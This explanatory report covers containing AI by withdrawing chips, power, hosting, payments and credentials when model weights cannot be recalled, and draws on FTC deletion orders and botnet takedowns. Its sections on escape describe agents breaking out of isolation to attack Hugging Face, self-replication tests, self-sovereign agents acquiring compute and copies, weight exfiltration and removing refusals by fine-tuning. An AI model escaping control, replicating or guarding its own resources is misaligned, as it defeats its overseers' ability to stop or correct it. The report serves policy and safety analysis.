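# Containing AI by controlling compute, hardware and credentials instead of deleting model weights

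## What an AI model needs in order to run

Cut-off means stopping an AI model by withdrawing something it needs to run, such as chips, electricity, a network connection, an account or money. The model is a computer file, which may survive. The approach appeals to people who study AI risk because files copy easily, and once a dangerous model's file has spread, nobody can show that every copy is gone. But running the file takes equipment and services that somebody has to own, pay for and keep supplied.

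### Weights, training and inference

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a small program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights to calculate a likely next fragment of text, then repeats the calculation with that fragment added. This loop produces answers, computer code and commands for other software. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the leading openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

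Training produces the weights. The developer starts with arbitrary numbers, has the program guess at text from an enormous collection, and corrects the numbers slightly after each round. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Both use compute, meaning chips and time on them. The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do thousands of multiplications at once and have fast memory to hold the weights. A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast links so they can work on one job.

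Training needs far more compute than inference. According to Barnett, a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards, though more GPUs allow more copies and faster answers. An authority that wants to stop training can therefore watch a limited number of very large sites. To stop inference, it would also have to reach much smaller installations, which Barnett considers substantially harder.

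Who holds the weights depends on how the developer offers the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet. Others can still obtain a closed model if somebody steals the weights or if the model itself sends them to an outside machine. Security specialists call both exfiltration.

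### From a stored file to an effect in the world

A model's text output has no effect until a person or program acts on it. In AI systems, that program is called a harness, or scaffold. It sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any command in it (such as opening a web page or running code) and returns the result to the model for the next step. A model together with its harness is called an agent.

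At an AI company, these parts are probably on different computers. A contributor to a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *but have the weights left the server*, describes three of them: an inference server that runs the model, a scaffold server that runs the agent's loop, and an execution server that runs the agent's code. An agent can take over the execution server and reach the internet from there without its weights being moved.

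A stored copy of an AI model may need up to nine other things, called dependencies, to run or to act in the world.

| Dependency | What it does | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keeps the weights while nothing is running | The developer; for open weights, download sites and everyone who has downloaded them |
| AI chips | Do the arithmetic of inference | Cloud companies and large AI developers; in smaller numbers, firms, universities and private owners |
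| Electricity | Powers the chips | Utilities and grid operators, or a site with its own generator |
| Cooling | Carries off heat, without which the chips slow down or switch off | The operator of the data centre, or the machine's owner |
| Network | Brings requests in and takes commands out | Internet service providers and data-centre operators |
| Hosting account | Gives the right to use rented chips | The cloud company, which can suspend it, and the customer |
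| Money | Pays for chips, power and services | Banks, card networks and payment firms; for cryptocurrency, whoever has the keys to the wallet |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys, tokens or certificates that prove to other computer systems who may do what | The organisation that issues them, and whoever has obtained them |
| Devices or people | Turn outputs into physical or social effects | The owners of the machines, and the people who follow the instructions |

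Not every copy needs all nine. Someone who owns a suitable machine doesn't need a hosting account. If that person only wants answers about, say, a pathogen, the copy doesn't need a network either, because the owner acts on the answers.

A dependency becomes a chokepoint when so few identifiable parties control it that they can withhold it. New AI chips come closest to being one. Barnett writes that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machinery. Chips already sold are harder to trace, although most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

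### Removal, recall, revocation and cut-off

Four actions against a dangerous model are easy to confuse but have different effects. Removing a model's weights from a website stops new downloads from that address but does not affect copies people have already saved.

Recalling a model means recovering or erasing every copy of its weights. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. It is difficult even before a leak, because ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions.

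Revoking access can stop someone from using a hosted model, but not an open-weight model on their own computer. If a developer closes a customer's account or withdraws a closed model, the customer can no longer use the model because they never had its weights.

Cut-off acts on a running copy. Whoever controls the power, the chips or the hosting account can stop the copy by withdrawing that resource, but someone can start the file again elsewhere by replacing what is missing. *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) separates four tasks of very different sizes: ending one process, shutting down one provider's services, coordinating action by many cloud, payment and network companies, and powering off every device that holds a runnable copy. The text is credited to the AI model Claude, so it is useful as a classification but weak as evidence.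 It notes that powering off every device would work, but only if someone knew where all the devices were.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, could block the AI agents attacking its systems, but only OpenAI, which was running the agents, could stop them. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when roughly 1,200 agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another, found a shared channel. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but they turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure and carried on until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting the runs down.

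### With an operator and without one

One of the two possible targets of a cut-off is a person who runs a dangerous model. In November 2026 Google reported what it described as probably the first fully automated cyberattack. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico's coverage, hackers who wrote their technical notes in Russian had set up agents to compare software before and after security updates. The agents used the differences to work out the flaws and wrote code to exploit them, with no human help. The victims were French media, entertainment and education websites. Although the attack was automated, people had built the system and kept it supplied. Investigators can look for such people through their accounts and payments, and the police can arrest them, but a person who loses one account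 can open another.

The other target is a system that nobody operates. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a project by researchers at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, describes software that obtains its own online resources and saves enough money to copy itself across cloud services, so it may keep running even if its original operator disappears. ITWeb lists four things such an agent must do together: earn revenue, hold the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buy its own compute, and replicate. An agent that did all four would leave no operator to punish. The July agents did none of the four, and somebody else had paid for every machine they used.

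Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* argues that an AI agent need not be conscious to protect its access to compute, money, credentials and copies of itself. An agent with a long-running objective may find it rational to do so, because losing them would frustrate the objective. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives two other possible causes in a study reported in Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*. Someone might instruct an agent to survive, or give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends. In both cases a human starts the system, so an operation that begins with an operator can continue without one.

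### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News coverage in 2026 used "rogue AI" for several kinds of event, which *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates. They include breaking in, or gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system as hackers do, and breaking out, or leaving the closed environment in which a developer has placed an agent. Sourbut wrote in October that both had happened, while full escape and infiltrating an organisation from within remained hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

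The July attack involved both breaking out and breaking in, unlike other cases from that summer. In tests by the evaluation company Irregular, models from Anthropic and OpenAI got into the systems of real organisations, but Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that they had no barrier to cross, because Irregular had given them internet access by mistake. Some experts reject the word "rogue" even for the July attack. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had carried out the task it was set by cheating. His objection concerns motive, but for cutting off an AI it matters more where the weights were running and who could switch off the machine.

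By that test, full escape means that a copy of the model runs on machines its developer does not control and keeps itself running. No such case appears to have become public by November 2026. Hayum's study still treats such agents as a future danger. It mentions Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could secure its own resources and reproduce, but adds that agents' abilities were limited at the time. One contributor to *but have the weights left the server*, discussing the July agents, knew of no disclosure or other reason to think that OpenAI's weights had leaked. The post that opened the discussion argues that a company that took days to notice the breakout should have to prove that no copy got away. That demand is fair, because the developer's silence is weak evidence that the weights did not leak.

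Researchers have tested self-replication, in which an AI system copies its weights to new machines and runs there without human help. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, put models into a computer network with planted weaknesses and told them to find the weaknesses and copy themselves. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that some models copied both their weights and their harness. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part, said he knew of nobody who had done this outside a test, and that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine would be very noticeable.

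Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its own experiments in October. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication cycle, although in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. A further weakness of the GLM-5.2 result is that the model was too big for the target devices, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a small, weaker model on each of them, as Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) explains. Anthropic estimates that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also quotes its researchers as saying that a model might break into data centres rapidly or trick people out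 of compute credits.

So full escape is still hypothetical, though several of its steps have been demonstrated under easy conditions. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion raises a halfway case, in which the harness escapes but the weights stay behind. The harness could then use stolen credentials to keep sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer could still cut the system off if it noticed what was happening.

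### The argument for cut-off

The case for containing AI by controlling what it depends on rests on six premises.

- Nobody can verify that every copy of the weights is gone. If deletion were reliable, it would be the simpler remedy.
- Stored weights do nothing. A file on a disk harms no one until somebody or something runs it.
- Running and acting have material dependencies. A copy needs physical equipment, and for most harmful purposes it also needs services or people.
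- Identifiable parties can withdraw enough of those dependencies. They must have the technical means and the authority, and whatever they leave in place must be too little for the copy to go on with.
- They can find the copy and act faster than an operator, or the copy itself, can re-establish it.
- The withdrawal costs less than the harm it prevents. Chips, power and networks also serve hospitals, businesses and households, and a broad cut-off would hit them too.

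If each running copy starts new ones at an average rate of *b* per day, and defenders stop each running copy at an average rate of *r* per day, the number of running copies changes in proportion to *b* − *r*, so it falls only while *r* is larger than *b*. Anthropic expects that the number of copies of a replicator spreading through household devices might double in a matter of days. If the doubling time were four days, defenders would have to stop the average copy within about six days of its start (four divided by the natural logarithm of two), and keep up that pace until none was running.

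## Why copied weights cannot be recalled

The case for controlling compute, hardware and credentials begins with the claim that nobody can verify that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. Any computer file poses this problem, and the way developers train and publish AI models adds to it. Companies and regulators have still tried to get models back or force their deletion, with some success where they knew who held the copies.

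### How the copies multiply

Someone who copies model weights from a server leaves the original file in place, and the copy works just as well. Getting a copy back doesn't help the owner, since the thief can keep another.

The transfer does take time. Barnett's figure for the leading open models is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which takes about 2 hours 13 minutes to move over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. Compression shortens this. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, mentions quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts a file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

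| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second, a common home speed | 22 hours 13 minutes | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |

Real transfers take longer, because few lines run at full speed with no other traffic. But defenders can also be slow, as when OpenAI took six days to notice that its July agents had carried on after Hugging Face locked them out. If the agents had been sending out weights, a 1-gigabit-per-second line at full speed could have carried 64 one-terabyte copies in that time.

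Some copies exist before any theft or publication. During training, developers save intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so erasing only the final file would achieve very little.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't track how many copies exist. Anyone who has the weights can put them on another website, share them over a peer-to-peer network, in which users' computers pass files directly to one another, or store them on an offline disk. By mid-2026 people had downloaded the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Downloads don't measure the number of copies, because a company that loads the same model onto new servers every day may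 add to the count each time, and copying the file from a colleague's disk doesn't add to it.

Usage figures also miss some use of open-weight models. OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different AI models, sent 60 percent of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report, which warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. OpenRouter's billing records don't cover models that companies run on their own machines.

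### Copies that no longer match the original

A website can block a known file by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. This works well on exact copies because identical files have identical hashes. Uren reports that the delivery company DoorDash uses hashes to check that the model files it has received are genuine. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and people who adapt a model usually change far more.

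People who have a copy of a model may fine-tune it (train it further on new data), quantise it, remove some of its weights, or merge it with another model. According to the NTIA, such changes typically take much less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Modified models are also very common. The National Law Review reports that roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen alone.

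It isn't always clear what would count as a copy. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If a government ordered Kimi deleted, a search for Kimi's hash wouldn't find Composer 2, which presumably contains much of what Kimi learned. An examiner might be able to show that one came from the other by comparing their weights, but would first need to obtain Anysphere's file.

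Some altered copies are more dangerous than the original. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, acknowledges that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, in some cases within minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked, so the test is better evidence about refusals than about the model's knowledge.

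When a developer finds a fault like this in a hosted model, it can correct the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch to it. Withers (2024) adds in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that new techniques may bring out dangerous abilities after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

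### Erasing copies and proving that none is left

A copy of the weights is easy to erase once someone has found it and is authorized to access the machine. Finding a copy is harder. Police have remotely deleted malware from strangers' computers, but that malware connected to servers the police had taken over, whereas a stored weights file doesn't connect to anything. Proving that no copies remain is harder still, because a search can't rule out copies on disks that nobody checked.

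The chance of complete deletion falls quickly as the number of holders grows. If every holder is ordered to delete the weights, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of obeying, the probability that all *n* holders obey is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is 95 percent for 5 holders, 37 percent for 100, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the authority knows who all the holders are.

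Barnett argues that nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone, even in the much easier case where the developer has published nothing and wants to cooperate. If a company trains a dangerous model that other countries know about, then erases every copy, rival governments will want evidence. The company could show them tamper-proof logs of everything that happened to the weights during training. Barnett replies that someone might have extracted the weights by a side-channel attack, which reconstructs data from physical traces of a chip's work, such as its power consumption. This would be much easier for the company than for an outsider, because the company has the chips. Inspectors could watch the company from the day they arrived, but someone might have taken a copy before then.

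Barnett concludes that the existence of such a model should lead governments to monitor the developer's inference, and that it would be far cheaper not to train the model at all. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, so the conclusion suits his employer. His reasoning about copies holds even if one rejects that conclusion. How much the reasoning matters depends on the standard of proof. A government that fears a rival's catastrophic weapon may want near certainty, while a regulator dealing with an ordinary product may accept a sworn statement. Someone may yet find a way to track weights securely from the first day of training, but it would have to be secure against the developer as well as outside thieves.

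Hardware is easier to inspect than weights. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. The inspectors would still have to know where the chips were, but nobody can quickly copy a chip.

### The LLaMA leak and the Mixtral release

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and tried to restrict the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it on to others. The Verge reported the leak on 8 March.

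Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including the code-hosting site GitHub, where a programmer had published a tool for downloading the weights. Some pages came down, but people who had the files continued to share them. Within weeks programmers had made compressed versions that ran on laptops. That July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and this time companies as well as researchers could download the weights.

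LLaMA leaked even though Meta had at first shared it only with a limited group of applicants who had agreed to its terms. The leak required only one person with access to pass the files on. The takedowns may have made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites, but there is no sign that they recovered any copies people had already saved.

In December 2023 the French company Mistral chose to release its Mixtral 8x7B model by posting a BitTorrent link. BitTorrent's inventor mainly wanted to spread the load of large downloads, but the system also prevents control by one party, which NTIA describes as its design goal. If Mistral had changed its mind the next day, it could have disconnected its own computers, but other people's computers would have kept supplying the file.

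### What the US government did about open weights

In findings published in July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) stated that developers who publish model weights "cannot rescind access" or moderate how people use them. President Biden had ordered the study of models with widely available weights the previous October, and NTIA gathered 332 public comments for it. In one comment, Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, called publication effectively irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, also treats recall after release as impossible.

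NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) nonetheless recommended no restrictions at the time. The agency judged that it had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, decide what level of risk would call for action, and restrict access to models that reached that level.

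NTIA saw that this advice has a timing problem. Evidence that a model is dangerous may appear only after its release, while restrictions work best before release. A government can wait for evidence that a car is faulty because the manufacturer can recall it. With open weights, by the time the evidence arrives, the government may be able to restrict only the equipment and services that people use to run them.

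Later policy has mostly left open weights unrestricted. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of large models' weights but exempted open-weight models. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing those controls.

The government's most drastic action that year affected hosted models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July. Z.ai cannot switch off GLM-5.2 for everyone in the same way, because it published the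 model's weights in mid-June.

That summer a crackdown on Chinese open-weight models looked likely. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. But the administration told AI developers it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, and on 24 November a White House official spoke of "strong support" for such models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives wanted to stop government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Hindustan Times reports that officials were also considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had taken no punitive action against the developers.

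A disclosure rule or a ban on government use might reduce demand for the models, but neither would remove existing copies. China's government has drafted export controls that could require approval before developers send the weights of some of the most advanced models abroad (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

### Deletion ordered by law

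American regulators have forced companies to delete AI models as punishment for misusing personal data, not to contain a dangerous system. A leading case concerned Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

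A settlement that became final in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with the photos. Lawyers call the last requirement algorithmic disgorgement, on the principle that an offender should give up what it gained from the offence.

The FTC relied mainly on documents to check the deletions. Everalbum had to confirm them in writing and file a compliance report under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could demand further reports and records. These measures make lying risky for a company and its managers, but a sworn statement can't establish that no employee took a copy home.

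The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy models derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, in a case over face recognition in shops, the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and to instruct third parties to delete theirs. This comes closer to recall because it extends to those who received the material, but only to the recipients Rite Aid can identify.

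In all of these cases, the FTC could identify, summon and punish the company, and the company was giving up something of limited value to stay in business. A developer or state that had to delete one of the world's most capable models would lose much more and would have a stronger reason to hide a copy. In March 2023, the FTC could have ordered Meta to delete its own LLaMA files, but that would not have removed the copies strangers had downloaded through BitTorrent.

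### What takedowns, early action and hosting bans can save

Takedowns make a model harder to find. In its comment to NTIA, GitHub argued that material on the internet is normally obscure, and that wide availability depends on platforms that help people discover and share it. Someone with a passing interest in a model may give up if the usual site no longer has it. NTIA adds that takedown requests may have more effect on large or heavily used models, because people are more likely to run them in commercial data centres, where a request can reach the operator. Takedowns can therefore slow a model's spread, but they do not recover copies that people already have, and they do little to stop someone determined to find one.

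The authorities have a better chance of containing a leak if they act early. Barnett accepts that they might be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group has them. If there are five known holders and each has a 99 percent chance of obeying an order to delete, deletion will probably succeed, although nobody could be sure that it had. But the authorities may have to act very fast. If every holder sent a one-terabyte copy to one new person over a 1-gigabit line as soon as the last transfer ended, one copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, in about 22 hours. Many leaks will spread more slowly, because few people would share so eagerly. The authorities may have longer if a thief wants to keep the weights secret and use them, but they may never discover the theft.

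MacCarthy makes the most ambitious proposal, which is for the US government to review open-weight models as it does closed ones and ban those that fail. Tony Peng, a reporter on AI, calls such a ban useless because weights spread around the world in minutes and only law-abiding Americans would lose access. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, even though some people break those laws. He argues that anyone who wanted a banned model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these. He expects the model would go underground and ordinary companies wouldn't want to use it.

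MacCarthy is probably right that a ban would work on ordinary companies. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved service providers based in the United States, and those providers would presumably obey a ban. But he overstates his case when he says that bad actors would have to use a big platform or cloud company. Mixtral's first users didn't need a big platform, and someone with suitable hardware doesn't need a cloud company. Peng also exaggerates how quickly a model can be downloaded, since a terabyte takes most of a day on a common home connection, but his objection doesn't depend on speed. People outside the United States could spend a week downloading the model and still have it. MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach companies and data centres abroad, and he hopes for cooperation with China.

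A ban would also need to define what it covers. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives the examples of an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a version that an American start-up has improved, and a derivative hosted in Europe. It also describes a use that a ban might prevent. After the July attack, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models had blocked the work. An American ban could also face a constitutional challenge because it's unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, raises this point about any system for licensing weights.

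A review before release could keep a dangerous model from spreading at all, if the developer obeyed and nobody stole the weights. Once people have the file, a hosting ban cuts off those who depend on download sites and rented chips. People who have saved a copy can still use the model if they can run it on their own machines or rent chips abroad.

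## What botnet takedowns show about copied software

A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls over the internet. Each computer holds a copy of the same malicious program, or malware, usually without its owner's knowledge. Police and security companies have had to stop these programs on huge numbers of machines they couldn't visit, so botnets are the closest tested precedent for stopping copied model weights.

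The owner of an infected computer unknowingly supplies the malware with chips, electricity and network access. The malware usually still needs instructions, which it gets by contacting a command server, a machine the attacker controls. Most takedowns target the connection to that server and leave the copies on the infected computers.

### Conficker and the blocked domain names

In November 2008 a program now called Conficker began spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. As a worm, it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

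Older malware carried a short, fixed list of command servers, which defenders could block. Conficker generated 250 new domain names (internet addresses such as example.com) every day and tried to contact them. Its author could reach the infected machines by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to block them all. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the names and could list them in advance. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names before the author could register them.

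The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an account based on interviews with 15 members, describes how quickly Conficker's author responded. By mid-February a new version could receive updates without contacting a domain. Another version, Conficker C, appeared in late February. It was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, across more than 100 national and general top-level domains such as .cn and .com. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The defenders had less than three weeks to arrange for registries around the world to block the names.

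Each machine running Conficker C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 domain names. If the defenders missed one name and the worm's author registered it, about 1 percent of those machines would contact it that day. With an earlier version, one missed name could reach every connected machine running it. A single mistake therefore did less damage with Conficker C, but the defenders had 200 times as many names to block, and machines that got an update could pass it on. Some of the defenders thought the 50,000 names were a decoy to waste their time.

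Blocking also has to continue for as long as the copies exist. Shortly before Conficker appeared, the security firm FireEye used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. Internet companies had cut off McColo, the firm that hosted Srizbi's command servers, and ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* cites a temporary drop in spam of 60 to 75 percent. FireEye then kept registering Srizbi's fallback domain names for about two weeks, but couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

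The Conficker group had more support. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), it had more than 300 member organisations by November 2009. Every month it sent 110 registry operators a list of domain names for the next several months, and automated checks confirmed that the operators had blocked each name before its date.

The block failed in places. The worm's author moved nearly a million computers to Conficker C. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) attributes this to small errors by the defenders on two occasions in March 2009. In April those computers received a program that sold fake antivirus software. The attackers then did little with the network and eventually abandoned it.

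Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed considered the blocking a success, though they were judging their own work. The malware's author may also have been frightened by the publicity, and the report acknowledges that the author "did not seem to have tried" very hard. The episode is good evidence that defenders can keep up a worldwide block, but weaker evidence that the block would have stopped a determined opponent.

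Cleaning the infected machines went much worse. A year after the outbreak, the two earliest versions were still on between five and thirteen million computers. Asghari and colleagues studied almost six years of records from the defenders' sinkhole, servers that received traffic sent to the captured domain names and logged every infected machine that connected. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. National clean-up centres in countries such as Germany and Japan had made no visible difference, and infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

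Nobody wanted Conficker, but few owners had a reason to look for it, because it used too little computing power or network capacity to slow their machines noticeably. Some internet providers may have thought a botnet without a controller wasn't worth the trouble. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, still counted more than 2.5 million infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. That count covers the whole year, so it isn't comparable with the Delft researchers' estimate of machines infected at one time and doesn't show that the worm was growing again.

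### Emotet's servers and its return

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details and became a service that sold access to infected computers to other criminals. Its operators ran several hundred servers around the world. On 26 January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of this infrastructure from the inside (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021).

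The police then replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file they had written, which infected computers downloaded during a scheduled update. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file stopped Emotet's operators from communicating with the computers but didn't remove other malware that had arrived through Emotet. The computers now contacted a police server, which let investigators collect evidence and identify victims. The file was set to disable Emotet itself on 25 April.

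The police code left the Emotet file on the disk, although news reports called the operation an uninstall. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, found that the code deleted the settings that started Emotet automatically, tried and failed to move the file, and closed the program. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by a Frankfurt cybercrime prosecutor, confirms that the file stayed on each machine in quarantine. Even though the police controlled the whole command network, they cut Emotet off thoroughly but did not delete it.

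The number of computers the police reached is uncertain. German police counted more than 50,000 systems that had switched to their server. The American figure of 1.6 million covers computers, identified by internet address, that appeared to have been infected at some point between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. One computer can appear under several addresses, and some owners will have removed Emotet before the takedown. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported that roughly one million machines were being cleaned. The German count is closer to what the police could observe, though it may still be higher than the number of completed removals. Jérôme Segura of Malwarebytes pointed out in Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices* that some machines might have received the file without running the removal, because the timer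 delayed it for so long.

Emotet stayed down for almost ten months. In mid-November 2021 its operators set up new command servers, and another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) called the comeback surprising. By 15 November the revived botnet was sending infected emails again (Duncan, *Emotet Returns*, 2021).

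The police had taken Emotet's servers and disabled the copies, but its operators could still produce new versions, and TrickBot gave them a way back onto victims' machines. Security companies had removed 94 percent of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but researchers at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the next 11 months (Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, 2021).

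### PlugX and its delete command

PlugX is malware for spying. In 2024, police removed a version that came from a hacking group called Mustang Panda. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware Used*, the Chinese government had paid the group to develop it. Many owners of infected computers were still unaware of it, although security companies had published warnings.

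French police and the French security company Sekoia.io led the operation. They controlled a command server and found that this version of PlugX would delete itself if the server sent it a command to do so. The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it didn't disturb the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. From August 2024 the FBI obtained nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania, the last expiring on 3 January 2025. By then it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. ITPro's *US authorities just purged malware from thousands of devices across the world* gives more than 4,200 as the worldwide total, but the figure from the court-authorised operation covers only American machines.

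Sekoia.io also reported operations in ten countries. The operations sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses, or almost eleven per address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. We can't tell from these numbers how many computers were clean afterwards, because several machines can share an address and the server may have sent a command to the same machine more than once.

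The authorities kept PlugX's connection to its command server open and used it to erase the copies, rather than cutting off anything the malware depended on. This comes closer to recall than anything police did to Conficker or Emotet. The erasure lasts until somebody infects the computer again. Mustang Panda's members were still under investigation when the operation ended, and the FBI advised owners to install security updates to prevent reinfection.

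### Why remote deletion worked

The PlugX takedown shows that authorities can erase software from thousands of strangers' computers, and the Emotet takedown comes close to showing it. Both operations worked because the copies contacted a server that the authorities controlled and ran what it sent them. The computers' owners also didn't want to keep the malware, so they didn't disconnect their machines to save it or restore it from a backup afterwards.

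Defenders who capture a botnet's server can't use it to delete the malware if the malware rejects the server's commands. Conficker's author used encryption to stop anyone who registered one of its domain names from taking over the botnet. The defenders could respond to infected machines that contacted them but couldn't order those machines to delete the malware, although some researchers thought a skilled group could eventually hijack the botnet.

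| Copied software | Contacts a server that authorities could capture | Obeys a command to stop or delete itself | Wanted by the machine's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Yes | No, without breaking its protection | No |
| Emotet | Yes | Yes | No |
| PlugX, the version removed | Yes | Yes | No |
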